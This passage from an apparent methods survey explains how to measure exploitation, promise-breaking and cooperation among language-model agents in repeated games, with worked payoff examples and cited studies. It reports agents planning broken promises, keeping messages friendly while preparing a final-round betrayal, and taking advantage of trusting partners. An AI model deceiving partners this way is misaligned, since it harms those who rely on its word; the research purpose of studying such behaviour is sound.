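Y did better over the whole game than if nobody had ever cooperated, so the equilibrium benchmark shows no exploitation, although the equal-split benchmark does. Oddly, under the promise benchmark, Y lost 15 points but X gained nothing, because X's three rounds of temptation payoffs only made up for the three rounds of mutual defection that followed. Counting only the rounds in which X defected while Y cooperated, Y falls below the equilibrium payoff and X rises well above it.

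The equilibrium payoff is a reasonable benchmark because, in this game, a player can guarantee itself that much by always defecting, so an agent that earns less would have done better never to cooperate. This test is strict and misses a partner who takes most of the gains from cooperation but leaves a little. Kept promises are a natural standard if the agents made any, but the result depends on exactly what they promised. If X had promised to cooperate only for the first four rounds, it would not have broken its promise. An equal split can serve as a benchmark without an equilibrium or a promise, but it doesn't account for why one side earned less.

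A laboratory should also state the period over which it measures exploitation. If the equilibrium benchmark is applied to each round separately, every round of Record B counts as exploitation, with each player exploiting the other five times. Neither player exploits the other over the whole game, because both finish with 25.

### Defecting on a cooperator

The most direct measure of an exploiter counts how often it defects when its partner cooperates. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, had 11 language models and 50 people play 24 games, and their logs for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma include the frequency of gains from defecting on a cooperator. For a repeated game, we can express the same idea as a rate:

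rate of defecting on a cooperator = rounds in which X defects and Y cooperates / rounds in which Y cooperates

In Record A, Y cooperates in seven rounds and X defects in three of them, so X's rate is 3/7. Y's rate is 0, because Y never defects while X cooperates. The two turn-takers in Record B finish with equal scores and a higher total than the players in Record A. But both their rates are 1, so by this measure alone they look like the worst possible exploiters.

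Subtracting the number of one-sided rounds that favor one player from the number that favor the other removes the confusion. X has a surplus of three in Record A, and neither player has a surplus in Record B. Researchers should publish the counts as well as the rate, because a rate of 1 can come from a single round if the partner cooperates only once. Researchers also cannot infer from the rate that an agent picked out a trusting partner, because moves are simultaneous and an agent that always defects has a rate of 1 against anyone who ever cooperates.

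An agent with a low rate may still have betrayed its partner deliberately. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Both agents knew the length of the game. If GPT-5.1 cooperated throughout, Kimi's rate was 1/10, and with the payoffs above Kimi would have earned 32 points and GPT-5.1 27. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the reasons Kimi gave for its moves. The score for self-interest rose from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in rounds 4 to 9 and 94 in the last. Over the same periods, the score for the strength of Kimi's commitments fell from 79 to 55 and then 22, although its messages stayed friendly for most of the game.

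This is a single episode that the researchers chose as an illustration, and an agent's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its move. The combination is still useful because the actions show that the defection happened in round 10, and the reasons and messages suggest that it was deliberate.

### Payoff gaps in mixed groups

When different models play together, the simplest sign of exploitation is a difference in earnings. In the Diner's Dilemma in Shi and colleagues' *When Agents Lie*, the lone Llama agent earned 0.82 per round, compared with 2.37 for the four GPT agents. The study used Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 20 runs of ten rounds for each group composition.

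The table gives the average payoff of the smaller side and then of the larger one.

| Smaller side | Larger side | One agent, announcing first | One agent, announcing last | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82, 2.37 | 0.23, 2.68 | 4.38, 1.53 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02, 2.62 | −0.10, 2.67 | 0.64, 3.34 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15, 2.60 | 6.31, 1.82 | 5.12, 0.79 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99, 1.95 | 5.54, 1.98 | 4.33, 1.24 |

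The third row shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. When a single GPT agent announced first among four Llama agents, the Llama agents earned 2.60 each. They count as exploited if the benchmark is the 3 points of full cooperation, but not if it is the 2 points of the equilibrium. When the GPT agent announced last, they earned 1.82 each, which counts as exploitation under both benchmarks.

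We can also infer the orders from the payoffs if we assume that four diners always order the expensive dish. All five get 2 if the fifth diner orders it too, but if the fifth orders the cheap dish, it gets −1.8 and the others get 3.2 each. The lone Llama agent's payoff of 0.82 then means that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds. At that rate, the GPT agents would each earn 2.37, which is what they earned. The same calculation for the group with four Claude agents gives 52%. Among copies of itself, Llama ordered the cheap dish almost every time and earned 2.99.

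Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama trusting the others' announcements, while GPT and Claude did not treat announcements as binding. The gap was there from the first round, which suggests that the GPT and Claude agents did not have to learn to take advantage of Llama.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *When Agents Lie* reports a compliance rate, the share of cases in which an agent's action matched what another agent had announced. In the group with four GPT agents, Llama's actions matched the GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time, and the GPT agents' actions matched Llama's announcements 43% of the time. This is a small difference in the expected direction. In the group with four Claude agents, where Llama lost more, the corresponding figures were 55% and 80%, a difference in the opposite direction. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive dish and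 then ordered the cheap one in nearly every round, so they hardly treated their own announcements as binding.

The explanation fits the two-agent column even less well, because two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned far more than their partners. Perhaps Llama orders the cheap dish more often in some groups than in others, regardless of what anyone has announced. Running the same groups without announcements would test this. If the gap remained, misplaced trust in announcements could not be the cause.

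A large gap can also appear when nobody has lost anything. In the El Farol Bar game, an agent gets 0 for staying at home. If it goes out, it gets 10 when fewer than half the group go and −5 otherwise. When one Claude agent announced first in a group with four Llama agents, it earned 7.40 and they earned 0.04. That gap of 7.36 is nearly five times the one between Llama and GPT in the restaurant. But Llama agents also mostly stayed at home in all-Llama groups, where they earned 0.01, so the Claude agent took an opportunity they had left unused and made them no worse off.

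This comparison suggests another benchmark for a model's payoff in a mixed group, which is what it earns in the same game among copies of itself. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama's payoff fell from 2.99 among copies to 0.82 in the mixed group, but in El Farol it did not fall.

### Broken promises and who pays for them

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, use kept promises as their benchmark. They tested nine models in one-shot versions of six games, including the Diner's Dilemma, a public goods game and El Farol, with groups of three to five players. The prompt told the model which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. The researchers went through every distinct combination of announcements, so they could list in advance every case in which breaking a promise would benefit the model.

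They sort each broken promise by how it changes the agent's own payoff and how it changes a measure of group welfare, such as total contributions in the public goods game. They calculate both changes by assuming that all the other agents do what they announced.

| Category | Agent's own payoff | Group welfare | Rate when available | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% | About 29% |
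| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% | About 16% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% | About 3% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% | About 9% |

The fourth column is the opportunity-conditioned rate. For a category *C*, it is

exploitation rate for *C* = situations in which the agent breaks its promise in a way that belongs to *C* / situations in which a deviation of type *C* was available

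Exploitation rates are calculated per opportunity so that a model doesn't look virtuous merely because it had nothing to gain in a game. "Exploitation" here means making use of an opportunity, so even altruistic deviations have an exploitation rate. Only the rate for selfish deviations comes close to measuring exploitation of other agents.

Agents broke their promises in 56.6% of situations on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The last column of the table averages the published results over models, games and group sizes. It shows that about half of the broken promises were win-win and only slightly more than a quarter were selfish.

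The selfish rate of 38.4% understates how often the models act selfishly when selfishness is the only way to gain. In the Weakest Link game, a player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. Suppose an agent has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort announced by anyone else is 2. Keeping the promise earns −4. Lowering its effort to 2 earns 2 and harms nobody, which makes it a win-win deviation. Lowering it to 1 earns 1 and lowers everyone else's payoff, which makes it a selfish deviation. A sensible agent chooses 2, and the formula then counts a selfish opportunity that the agent did not take.

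The Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game have no such alternative, because every profitable deviation harms the group. The published results imply that models took the selfish opportunity about 76% of the time in the first game and 66% in the second. Shi and colleagues read the gap between 72.9% and 38.4% as a sign that most models would rather exploit win-win opportunities than free-ride. Part of that gap comes from overlap between the categories.

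Even a selfish deviation can leave everyone at or above the equilibrium payoff, as with the lone free-rider in the four-agent declaration. Suppose five players in this study's public goods game all promise to contribute their 5 tokens, and one contributes nothing. The other four end with 6 points each, which is 1.5 less than if everyone had kept the promise but 1 more than if nobody had contributed.

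The study's main limit is that the researchers assigned the announcements. Shi and colleagues did this to give every model identical opportunities, and they argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. But the assigned announcements largely determine how often a given strategy counts as lying. GPT-5 broke its promise in 83% of public goods situations at every group size, always selfishly. An agent that always contributes nothing would produce the same figure, because five of the six possible announcements are above zero. In a game with two actions, an agent that always takes the same action would break its promise 50% of the time. The rate therefore partly measures how often the researchers assigned an action that the model would not have chosen.

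In *When Agents Lie*, agents wrote their own announcements. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its promises in Weakest Link, while GPT-5 had broken 83% of its assigned promises in the same game. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises, compared with 50% of assigned promises for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the model versions differ and the later games had ten rounds, but it suggests that how often agents break assigned promises is a poor predictor of how often they break their own.

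The other limit is that the researchers queried one agent at a time, so no other agent trusted the announcement, adjusted to it or lost points. The harm in each category assumes the remaining players would have kept their word, so the study measures readiness to exploit. The researchers also took the most common of five answers as the model's decision, which hides a good deal of variation for some models. Qwen3-30B, for example, gave the same answer all five times in only 22% of situations.

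Whether agents know they are breaking a promise seems to depend on what they are prompted to write. GPT-5.1 judged the explanations for 20,428 broken promises in the one-shot games, and for most models the majority showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. But those agents were prompted only for brief reasoning. In *When Agents Lie*, agents first had to write a private plan of what they would announce and what they would do. In the games with the most promise-breaking, over 90% of the broken promises were already in the plan. The harness then showed agents their plan again before the final decision, which would have encouraged them to stick to it.

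### Partners built to extort

The measures so far look at the agent that gains. To measure how easily an agent becomes a victim, researchers can pair it with a scripted partner that takes advantage of cooperation in a known way. The standard choice comes from William Press and Freeman Dyson, who showed in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. They called such strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. An extortionate one enforces

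*s*X − 1 = *χ* (*s*Y − 1)

where *s*X and *s*Y are the long-run average payoffs per round, 1 is the payoff of mutual defection, and the extortion factor *χ* is greater than 1. With a factor of 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's.

X achieves this with four numbers, its probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. In a long game, X's cooperation rate cannot rise or fall forever, so the changes in its probability of cooperating from one round to the next must average zero. If X makes each change proportional to (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1), that expression must also average zero, which is the payoff relation. Dividing the expression by 13 keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

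| Last round (X, Y) | Payoffs | (X − 1) − 3(Y − 1) | Change in X's probability | X cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | −0.308 | 0.692 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 0, 5 | −13 | −1 | 0 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the probabilities of the "strong extortion" opponent in *SODE*, which also defects in the first round. If Y always defects, both players earn 1 point per round. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average and earns 3.73 points per round, while Y earns 1.91. X's gain over the 1-point baseline is then 2.73, three times Y's gain of 0.91. Y therefore does best in a long game by cooperating in every round, even though X earns more.

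Extortion of this kind is a hard case for the equilibrium benchmark. Y earns nearly twice what it would under mutual defection, so by that benchmark it is not exploited. But it earns much less than the 3 points each player would get from mutual cooperation, and much less than an equal split.

A generous zero-determinant strategy reverses the roles. It measures payoffs from mutual cooperation and takes the larger share of any loss:

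3 − *s*X = *χ* (3 − *s*Y)

With a factor of 3, a partner that always defects earns 2.23 per round, while the generous player earns only 0.69. The partner would earn 3 by cooperating, so abusing this generosity is not profitable in the long run.

### Two measures of the victim

*SODE* had five small open-weight models play 30-round games against a strong version (factor 3) and a mild version (factor 1.5) of each strategy. Each model played 50 games against each opponent. The researchers calculated two numbers for each model.

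Discrimination between partners is the model's cooperation rate with generous opponents minus its rate with extortionate ones. The drop after betrayal compares what the model does after different rounds:

drop after betrayal = cooperation rate after mutual cooperation − cooperation rate after cooperating with a defector

| Model | Discrimination between partners | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
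| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The first three are reasoning models. Qwen3-8B almost always stopped cooperating after a betrayal, while the small Llama model cooperated more after being betrayed than after mutual cooperation. *SODE* calls this pattern "passive compliance" and attributes it to instruction-tuned models in general, but two models are too few to support such a broad conclusion. The division into two types is also not clean, because Olmo's results are closer to Gemma's than to the other reasoning models'.

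A model can score high on both measures and still earn little. The strong extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so one act of retaliation can keep both players defecting until the agent cooperates unilaterally again. The reasoning models' results against extortioners clustered near 1 point each. An agent that refuses to be extorted gives up 0.91 points per round in the long run to deny its opponent 2.73. Refusing makes sense if others are watching or if the opponent might change its strategy, but neither applies to a scripted partner in a closed game. The measures are best read as signs of resistance to exploitation, and the payoffs show how many points the agent lost by resisting.

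Discrimination is close to zero both for agents that always cooperate and for agents that always defect, though only the first are easy to exploit. Researchers therefore need to report the two cooperation rates along with their difference. The drop after betrayal depends on which situations arise. In Record A, Y cooperates after all four rounds of mutual cooperation and after two of the three betrayals, so its drop is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. In Record B, mutual cooperation never occurs, so the drop is undefined. Each player in Record B does respond to every defection by defecting in the next round, but looking from one move to the next can't show whether this is retaliation or turn-taking.

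*SODE* also hints at when models take advantage of others. In one-shot games, each model saw a stranger's reputation score, from −5 to +5, and was told whether its own choice would be public or anonymous. Models generally cooperated more with partners who had higher scores. When the choice was anonymous, however, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect +5 than against those with +4. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when doing so can't hurt the model's own reputation. The deviation is small, but an overall defection rate would not reveal this kind of targeting.

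In another experiment, five anonymous copies of one model played each other in pairs. In some groups, prompts told two members to keep cooperating. Those groups show how ordinary agents behave when easy targets are available, though they are not an unmodified baseline. The persistent cooperators raised the cooperation rate of the other Qwen agents by 14 percentage points and lowered that of the other Llama agents by about 12. The small Llama model barely defended itself against extortion, but it also cooperated less when it had more cooperative partners, so a model that is easy to exploit can evidently still harm others.

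### Exploitability

Exploitation is something that happened in a run. Exploitability is a property of an agent's strategy, and an agent can be highly exploitable without ever meeting a partner that takes advantage of it. For a strategy *σ* in a two-player game,

exploitability(*σ*) = max*τ* *u*(*τ*, *σ*) − *v*

Here *u*(*τ*, *σ*) is what an opponent earns by playing *τ* against *σ*, the maximum is over all the opponent's strategies, and *v* is what the opponent would earn in equilibrium.

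Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability and earn 0 on average. If an agent shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this can win 60% of rounds and lose 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 points per round. This average gain is the agent's exploitability, which equals |2*q* − 1| for an agent that shows heads with probability *q*.

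In repeated play, an agent can be exploited even if it plays heads and tails equally often. If it strictly alternates, an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round, so the agent's exploitability is 1. If another agent switches after 70% of rounds, the opponent can predict its choice 70% of the time and gain an average of 0.4 per round. Looking only at the overall frequency of heads would put both agents' exploitability at zero.

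Nobody can try every opposing strategy against a language model. Instead, a researcher can train a program to predict the agent's next move from earlier rounds, then measure the program's winnings in rounds it was not trained on. This gives a lower bound on the most an opponent could win, since a better predictor might win more. The scripted opponents in *SODE* also give only lower bounds. For example, against an agent that always cooperates, the strong extortioner earns 3.73 points per round, while an opponent that always defects earns 5.

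In matching pennies, the agent loses whatever the opponent gains. This is not true of social dilemmas, so the formula can mislead there. The table applies the formula to three strategies in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium payoff is 10. "Tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

| Agent's strategy | Best-responding opponent earns | Exploitability | Agent earns |
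|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tit for tat | 32 | 22 | 27 |
| Always cooperate | 50 | 40 | 0 |

The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The opponent then earns 22 points more than at equilibrium, but the agent playing tit for tat also earns 17 more. An agent that always defects has a perfect exploitability score of 0 but earns far less. For social dilemmas, researchers should therefore report what the agent earns against a best-responding opponent. Low exploitability also doesn't show how an agent treats others. In the restaurant game, the GPT agents were impossible to exploit because they ordered the expensive dish every time, and they profited whenever Llama didn't order it.

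### Is a stronger negotiator exploiting its partner?

In bargaining, a more capable agent may get a larger share even when both sides agree freely and tell the truth. In one M3-BENCH game, two players have at most five rounds to agree on how to divide 10 points. They take turns proposing a split, which the other player accepts or rejects. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5%, and both get nothing if they never agree.

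Suppose they agree at once that the first player gets 7 points and the second gets 3. Compared with no deal, both have gained. Compared with an equal split, the second player is 2 points short. For the equilibrium, we have to work backwards from the last round, assuming that points are divisible and that a player accepts any offer worth as much as waiting:

1. In round 5, the first player proposes and can keep all 10 points, because rejection leaves both with nothing.
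2. In round 4, the second player must offer 9.5 and keeps 0.5.
3. In round 3, the first player must offer 95% of that 0.5 and keeps about 9.53.
4. In round 2, the second player must offer about 9.05 and keeps 0.95.
5. In round 1, the first player must offer about 0.90 and keeps 9.10.

By this benchmark, the second player did very well, getting more than three times its equilibrium share. The same deal is unfair, acceptable or generous depending on what it is compared with. A larger share may also come from a player's position rather than its skill, because the player who proposes first also proposes last. Having each pair of models play both positions separates these effects. If a model gets 7 points when it proposes first and 5 when it proposes second, it averages 6 out of 10 and the other model averages 4, and only the difference between those averages can reflect ability.

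I would not call the difference alone exploitation. The weaker negotiator has gained from the deal, and the stronger one has not relied on the weaker one's cooperation or trust. An equal split may be the right standard if a company deploys agents on behalf of customers who are entitled to equal treatment, but then the complaint about an unequal split is about fairness.

The conclusion changes when one side has to trust the other. In M3-BENCH's loan game, a lender can lend 10 points at 20% interest, which the borrower turns into 16. If the borrower repays 12, the lender gains 2 points and the borrower gains 4. If the borrower defaults and pays a penalty of 2, it keeps 14 and the lender loses 10. The default leaves the lender worse off than if it had made no loan, and the borrower gains because the lender trusted it. The contract games in which customers broke agreements with cooperative suppliers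 are the same kind of case.

A seller may accept a low price because the buyer bargained well, or because the buyer lied about a competing offer. The price is the same in both cases, so researchers need the agents' messages to tell them apart. They also need to record the lowest price at which each seller would still gain and the highest price at which each buyer would still gain, to tell whether a poor deal was worse than no deal.

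## Change over rounds and generations

A group that cooperates half the time throughout a run has the same average cooperation rate as one that declines steadily from full cooperation to none. Agents can change their behaviour during a run as they react to one another. Over several generations, a population can also change without any individual agent changing, if users or experimenters copy the successful agents and drop the others.

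### Describing a trajectory

The slope is the average change in the cooperation rate per round, estimated by fitting a straight line. The round of first defection is the first round in which an agent defects. If the agent never defects, *SODE* sets this value to one more than the number of rounds, so the highest value in a ten-round game is 11. The last-round effect is the cooperation rate in the final round minus the rate in the round before. The table applies these measures to five agents that each play ten rounds (C for cooperate, D for defect).

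| Moves | Cooperation rate | Slope | First defection | Last-round effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCCCCCCCD | 90% | −0.055 | 10 | −1 |
| DCCCCCCCCC | 90% | +0.055 | 1 | 0 |
| CCCCDCCCCC | 90% | +0.006 | 5 | 0 |
| CCCCCCCCCC | 100% | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| DDDDDDDDDD | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The slope of an agent's cooperation rate over rounds can suggest a gradual decline even when its behaviour changed only in the last round. The round of first defection is the same for an agent that defects once at the start as for one that always defects. This measure works better for people, who typically cooperate for a while and then defect until the end. *SODE* looked for the same pattern in groups of five agents, but their cooperation often broke down irregularly, with isolated early defections or switching back and forth. Researchers should therefore publish the cooperation rate in every round and treat the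 slope and the round of first defection as summaries.

Last-round effects differ greatly between models. In Affonso's cooperation games, the prompt stated that there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% in round 9, then never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate stayed below 2.7% throughout. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 100% to 56.9% in round 10, still far above the 10 to 20% typical of people in a final round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake.

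Claude's 56.9% cooperation rate in round 10 depends heavily on its opponents, which were all scripted programs, including one that always defected. Over all rounds, Claude cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after one had defected. If it did the same in round 10, about 59% of its opponents must have cooperated in round 9. Its decline could therefore come entirely from reacting to defectors, with no last-round effect. This supports Affonso's observation that Claude does not abandon cooperative partners at the end.

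### Recovery after a shock

To measure recovery, researchers disturb a run and compare it with undisturbed runs. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, did this with groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents that harvested apples from six trees. A tree that lost its last apple never grew back. One to three times per game, the researchers removed apples at random. For a single indicator, such as the number of apples left, their score amounts to

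resilience = average over the run of (value in the disturbed run / value in the undisturbed run)

where the ratio counts as 1 before the shock. The formula as printed counts the lengths of the decline and the recovery twice, so anyone who reuses it should check that an unaffected group scores 1.

Suppose a group contributes 50% in every round of its undisturbed runs. After a shock at the end of round 4, it contributes 20%, 30% and 40%, and then 50% again for the last three rounds. The ratios of its contributions to the undisturbed level are 1 in each of the first four rounds, then 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so its score over ten rounds is 8.8/10 = 0.88. A group that stayed at 20% after the shock would score 0.64.

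The choice of reference matters as much as the formula. A group that always contributes 5% can hardly decline, and it scores a perfect 1 if it keeps contributing 5% after a shock. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every group with one common reference, but this also gives higher scores to groups that were doing better before the shock. Their human groups stayed resilient as the shocks became more frequent and severe. The GPT-4 groups deteriorated sharply, though less so when they could communicate. Every group included a program that harvested without restraint, so none of them was an unmodified population.

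A simpler test changes one move. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two players each choose a quantity in the standard model of two competing producers. Joint profit is highest when each chooses 3.75, while the equilibrium is 5 each. In round 6, the researchers set the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable reply to a partner who chooses 3.75, and the agent responded with 5. When they then cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. It both retaliated and forgave almost at once. This is a single demonstration, but a laboratory could apply the same shock in a branch of a saved run without changing the baseline.

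### A baseline that declines

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "anchoring agents", programs that always contribute everything, could prevent the collapse of a public goods game. The untreated runs, which had no anchoring agents, provide a baseline. In each run, ten agents started with 10 tokens each and played ten rounds, choosing in each round what share of their current wealth to contribute. The harness tripled the contributions and divided them equally, so each token returned 0.3 to its contributor. The researchers used three models, varied whether contributions were public and whether agents knew when the game would end, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 36 untreated runs.

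Investment typically started at about 55% and then fell, with a reported slope of −0.031 per round. At that rate, investment would drop from 55% in round 1 to about 27% in round 10. The slope describes the statistical model's reference condition, in which DeepSeek-V3 agents contributed anonymously, and is not an average of the untreated runs. The model's other coefficients imply quite different trajectories for conditions that differ from the reference in a single setting.

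| Condition without anchoring agents | Implied slope per round |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, anonymous | −0.031 |
| GPT-4.1, anonymous | −0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, anonymous | +0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3, public | 0.000 |

The baseline therefore declines for two of the three models when contributions are anonymous, and rises slightly for the third. These slopes are less certain than their *p*-values below 0.001 suggest. Each combination had only three runs, and the statistical model let runs differ in average level but not in slope, which tends to make slopes look too precise.

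Contributions can also grow while the share invested falls, because wealth carried over between rounds. A group that starts with 100 tokens and invests 55% contributes 55 tokens and ends the round with 210. If it then invests 51.9%, it contributes 109 tokens. Researchers who let wealth accumulate should report both the share and the amount.

Hu and colleagues also tried to find out why agents contributed what they did. In every round, each agent predicted the average contribution of the others, which allowed the researchers to split its own contribution into three parts:

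contribution = others' actual average + error in the prediction + difference between contribution and prediction

If an agent expects the others to contribute 35% and they contribute 40%, its prediction is 5 points too low, which is pessimism. If it contributes 25% itself, it gives 10 points less than it expects from them, which is free-riding. Tracking both gaps over time would help explain a decline in contributions, but asking for predictions may itself affect what agents give, so some runs should omit the question.

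### Cooperation that does not adapt

In other games, contributions barely change over the rounds, but agents don't necessarily have a good reason to keep contributing. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a collective-risk dilemma, a game that models climate policy. Six players each start with 40 units and pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

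An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If all six contribute that much, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40(1 − *p*). The average payoffs are equal when the risk *p* is 50%. A group that cares only about its average payoff should contribute nothing if the risk is lower, and exactly enough to reach the target if it is higher.

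The researchers had six copies of each of five models play ten games at every risk level from 0 to 100%, in 10-point steps. The last column of the table gives the share of the best achievable payoff that each model lost.

| Model | Units paid per agent at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
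| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok 4.20 paid about 20 units at every positive risk level, and its payments differed by at most 0.2 units between risks below and above 50%. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%. Four of the models also paid at zero risk, where a payment costs the agent money and helps nobody. Neither caution nor altruism can explain those payments, though strong caution might explain paying when the risk is low.

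In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether paying 2 units every round or paying nothing had the higher average payoff. Three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but their agents kept paying the same amount. The agents did react to their partners, though rarely in the most profitable way. Each model also played 200 games with five scripted partners. The models played only 186 of these 1,000 games optimally, and in all 186 the best strategy was to pay the equal share.

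Qwen3-235B agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, and almost all contributed nothing in the tenth. Their groups therefore missed the target, which they would have reached by repeating their previous contributions. This is the first pattern in the table of trajectories, where the slope of −0.055 makes the last-round drop look like a steady decline. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but with one Qwen agent in the group, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

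The base prompt never stated the agent's goal, which may explain some of the payments at zero risk. When the researchers added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude's payments at zero risk fell to 0.3 units, Gemini's to 1.4 and Qwen's to 4.8, while Grok still paid 36.7. Even with this goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low payment at 10% risk to the equal share at 90%. A laboratory testing whether cooperation depends on incentives should therefore include a condition in which cooperating brings no benefit.

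### How selection changes a population

Selection can change the average behaviour of a population even if every agent follows a fixed rule. In replicator dynamics, the standard model from evolutionary game theory, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In the earlier public goods game with two contributors and two free-riders, contributors earned 1 point and free-riders earned 2. The average was 1.5, so free-riding would spread and contributing would shrink, although everyone would have earned 2 points if all had contributed.

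This model assumes an infinitely large population, in which chance plays no part. In a finite one, researchers often use the Fermi copying rule. Agent *i* compares itself with a randomly chosen agent *j* and copies *j*'s strategy with probability

*P*(*i* copies *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*πⱼ* − *πᵢ*)))

Here *πᵢ* and *πⱼ* are the two agents' payoffs, and *β* is the intensity of selection. If *j* earned 0.3 more than *i* and the intensity is 1, *i* copies *j* with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 0.57. If *j* earned 0.3 less, the probability is about 0.43. At an intensity of 0, the probability is 0.5 whatever the payoffs. At an intensity of 4, it is about 0.77 when *j* earned 0.3 more.

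The strength of selection depends on the payoff scale as well as the intensity. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* uses an intensity of 1 with payoffs between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap gives a copying probability of only 0.73. Huynh and colleagues use the same intensity, but selection is much stronger because their payoffs run up to 40 units, and a gap of 3 units already gives a probability of 0.95.

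### The donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a simpler selection rule, in which the richer half of the population survives. Each run went as follows:

1. Twelve agents each wrote a strategy from a description of the game and received 10 units.
2. In each of 12 rounds, the harness paired donors with recipients. A donor could give up any amount, and the recipient received twice as much.
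3. Before deciding, the donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, what that partner had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back.
4. The six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own.
5. The new generation played again, for ten generations in total.

The researchers ran each of three models five times. Average final resources tended to rise over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell consistently with GPT-4o and showed no clear trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The graphs' scales run to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. These differences exaggerate the gap in generosity, because doubled gifts compound over the rounds. In each model's best run, the share that agents donated changed by an average of +4.35% per generation for Claude, +1.23% for Gemini and −1.65% for GPT-4o.

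Claude's agents were more generous from the first generation, and the more generous ones were more likely to survive. But runs of both Claude and Gemini varied widely, which Vallinder and Hughes interpret as sensitivity to starting conditions. Five runs cannot show whether the first strategies or later chance events determined the outcome. A laboratory could test this by restarting the same first generation several times and comparing the variation among those runs with the variation among runs that start from different first generations.

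It is also unclear how much selection contributed to the trends. New agents wrote their strategies after reading the old ones, and a model might make a strategy more generous with each rewrite, regardless of which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this problem. Populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents, whose prompts were rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts, replaced bankrupt ones. One market fined wrong answers, and another charged for the text that agents produced. The control was a neutral condition in which the researchers replaced two random agents per round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

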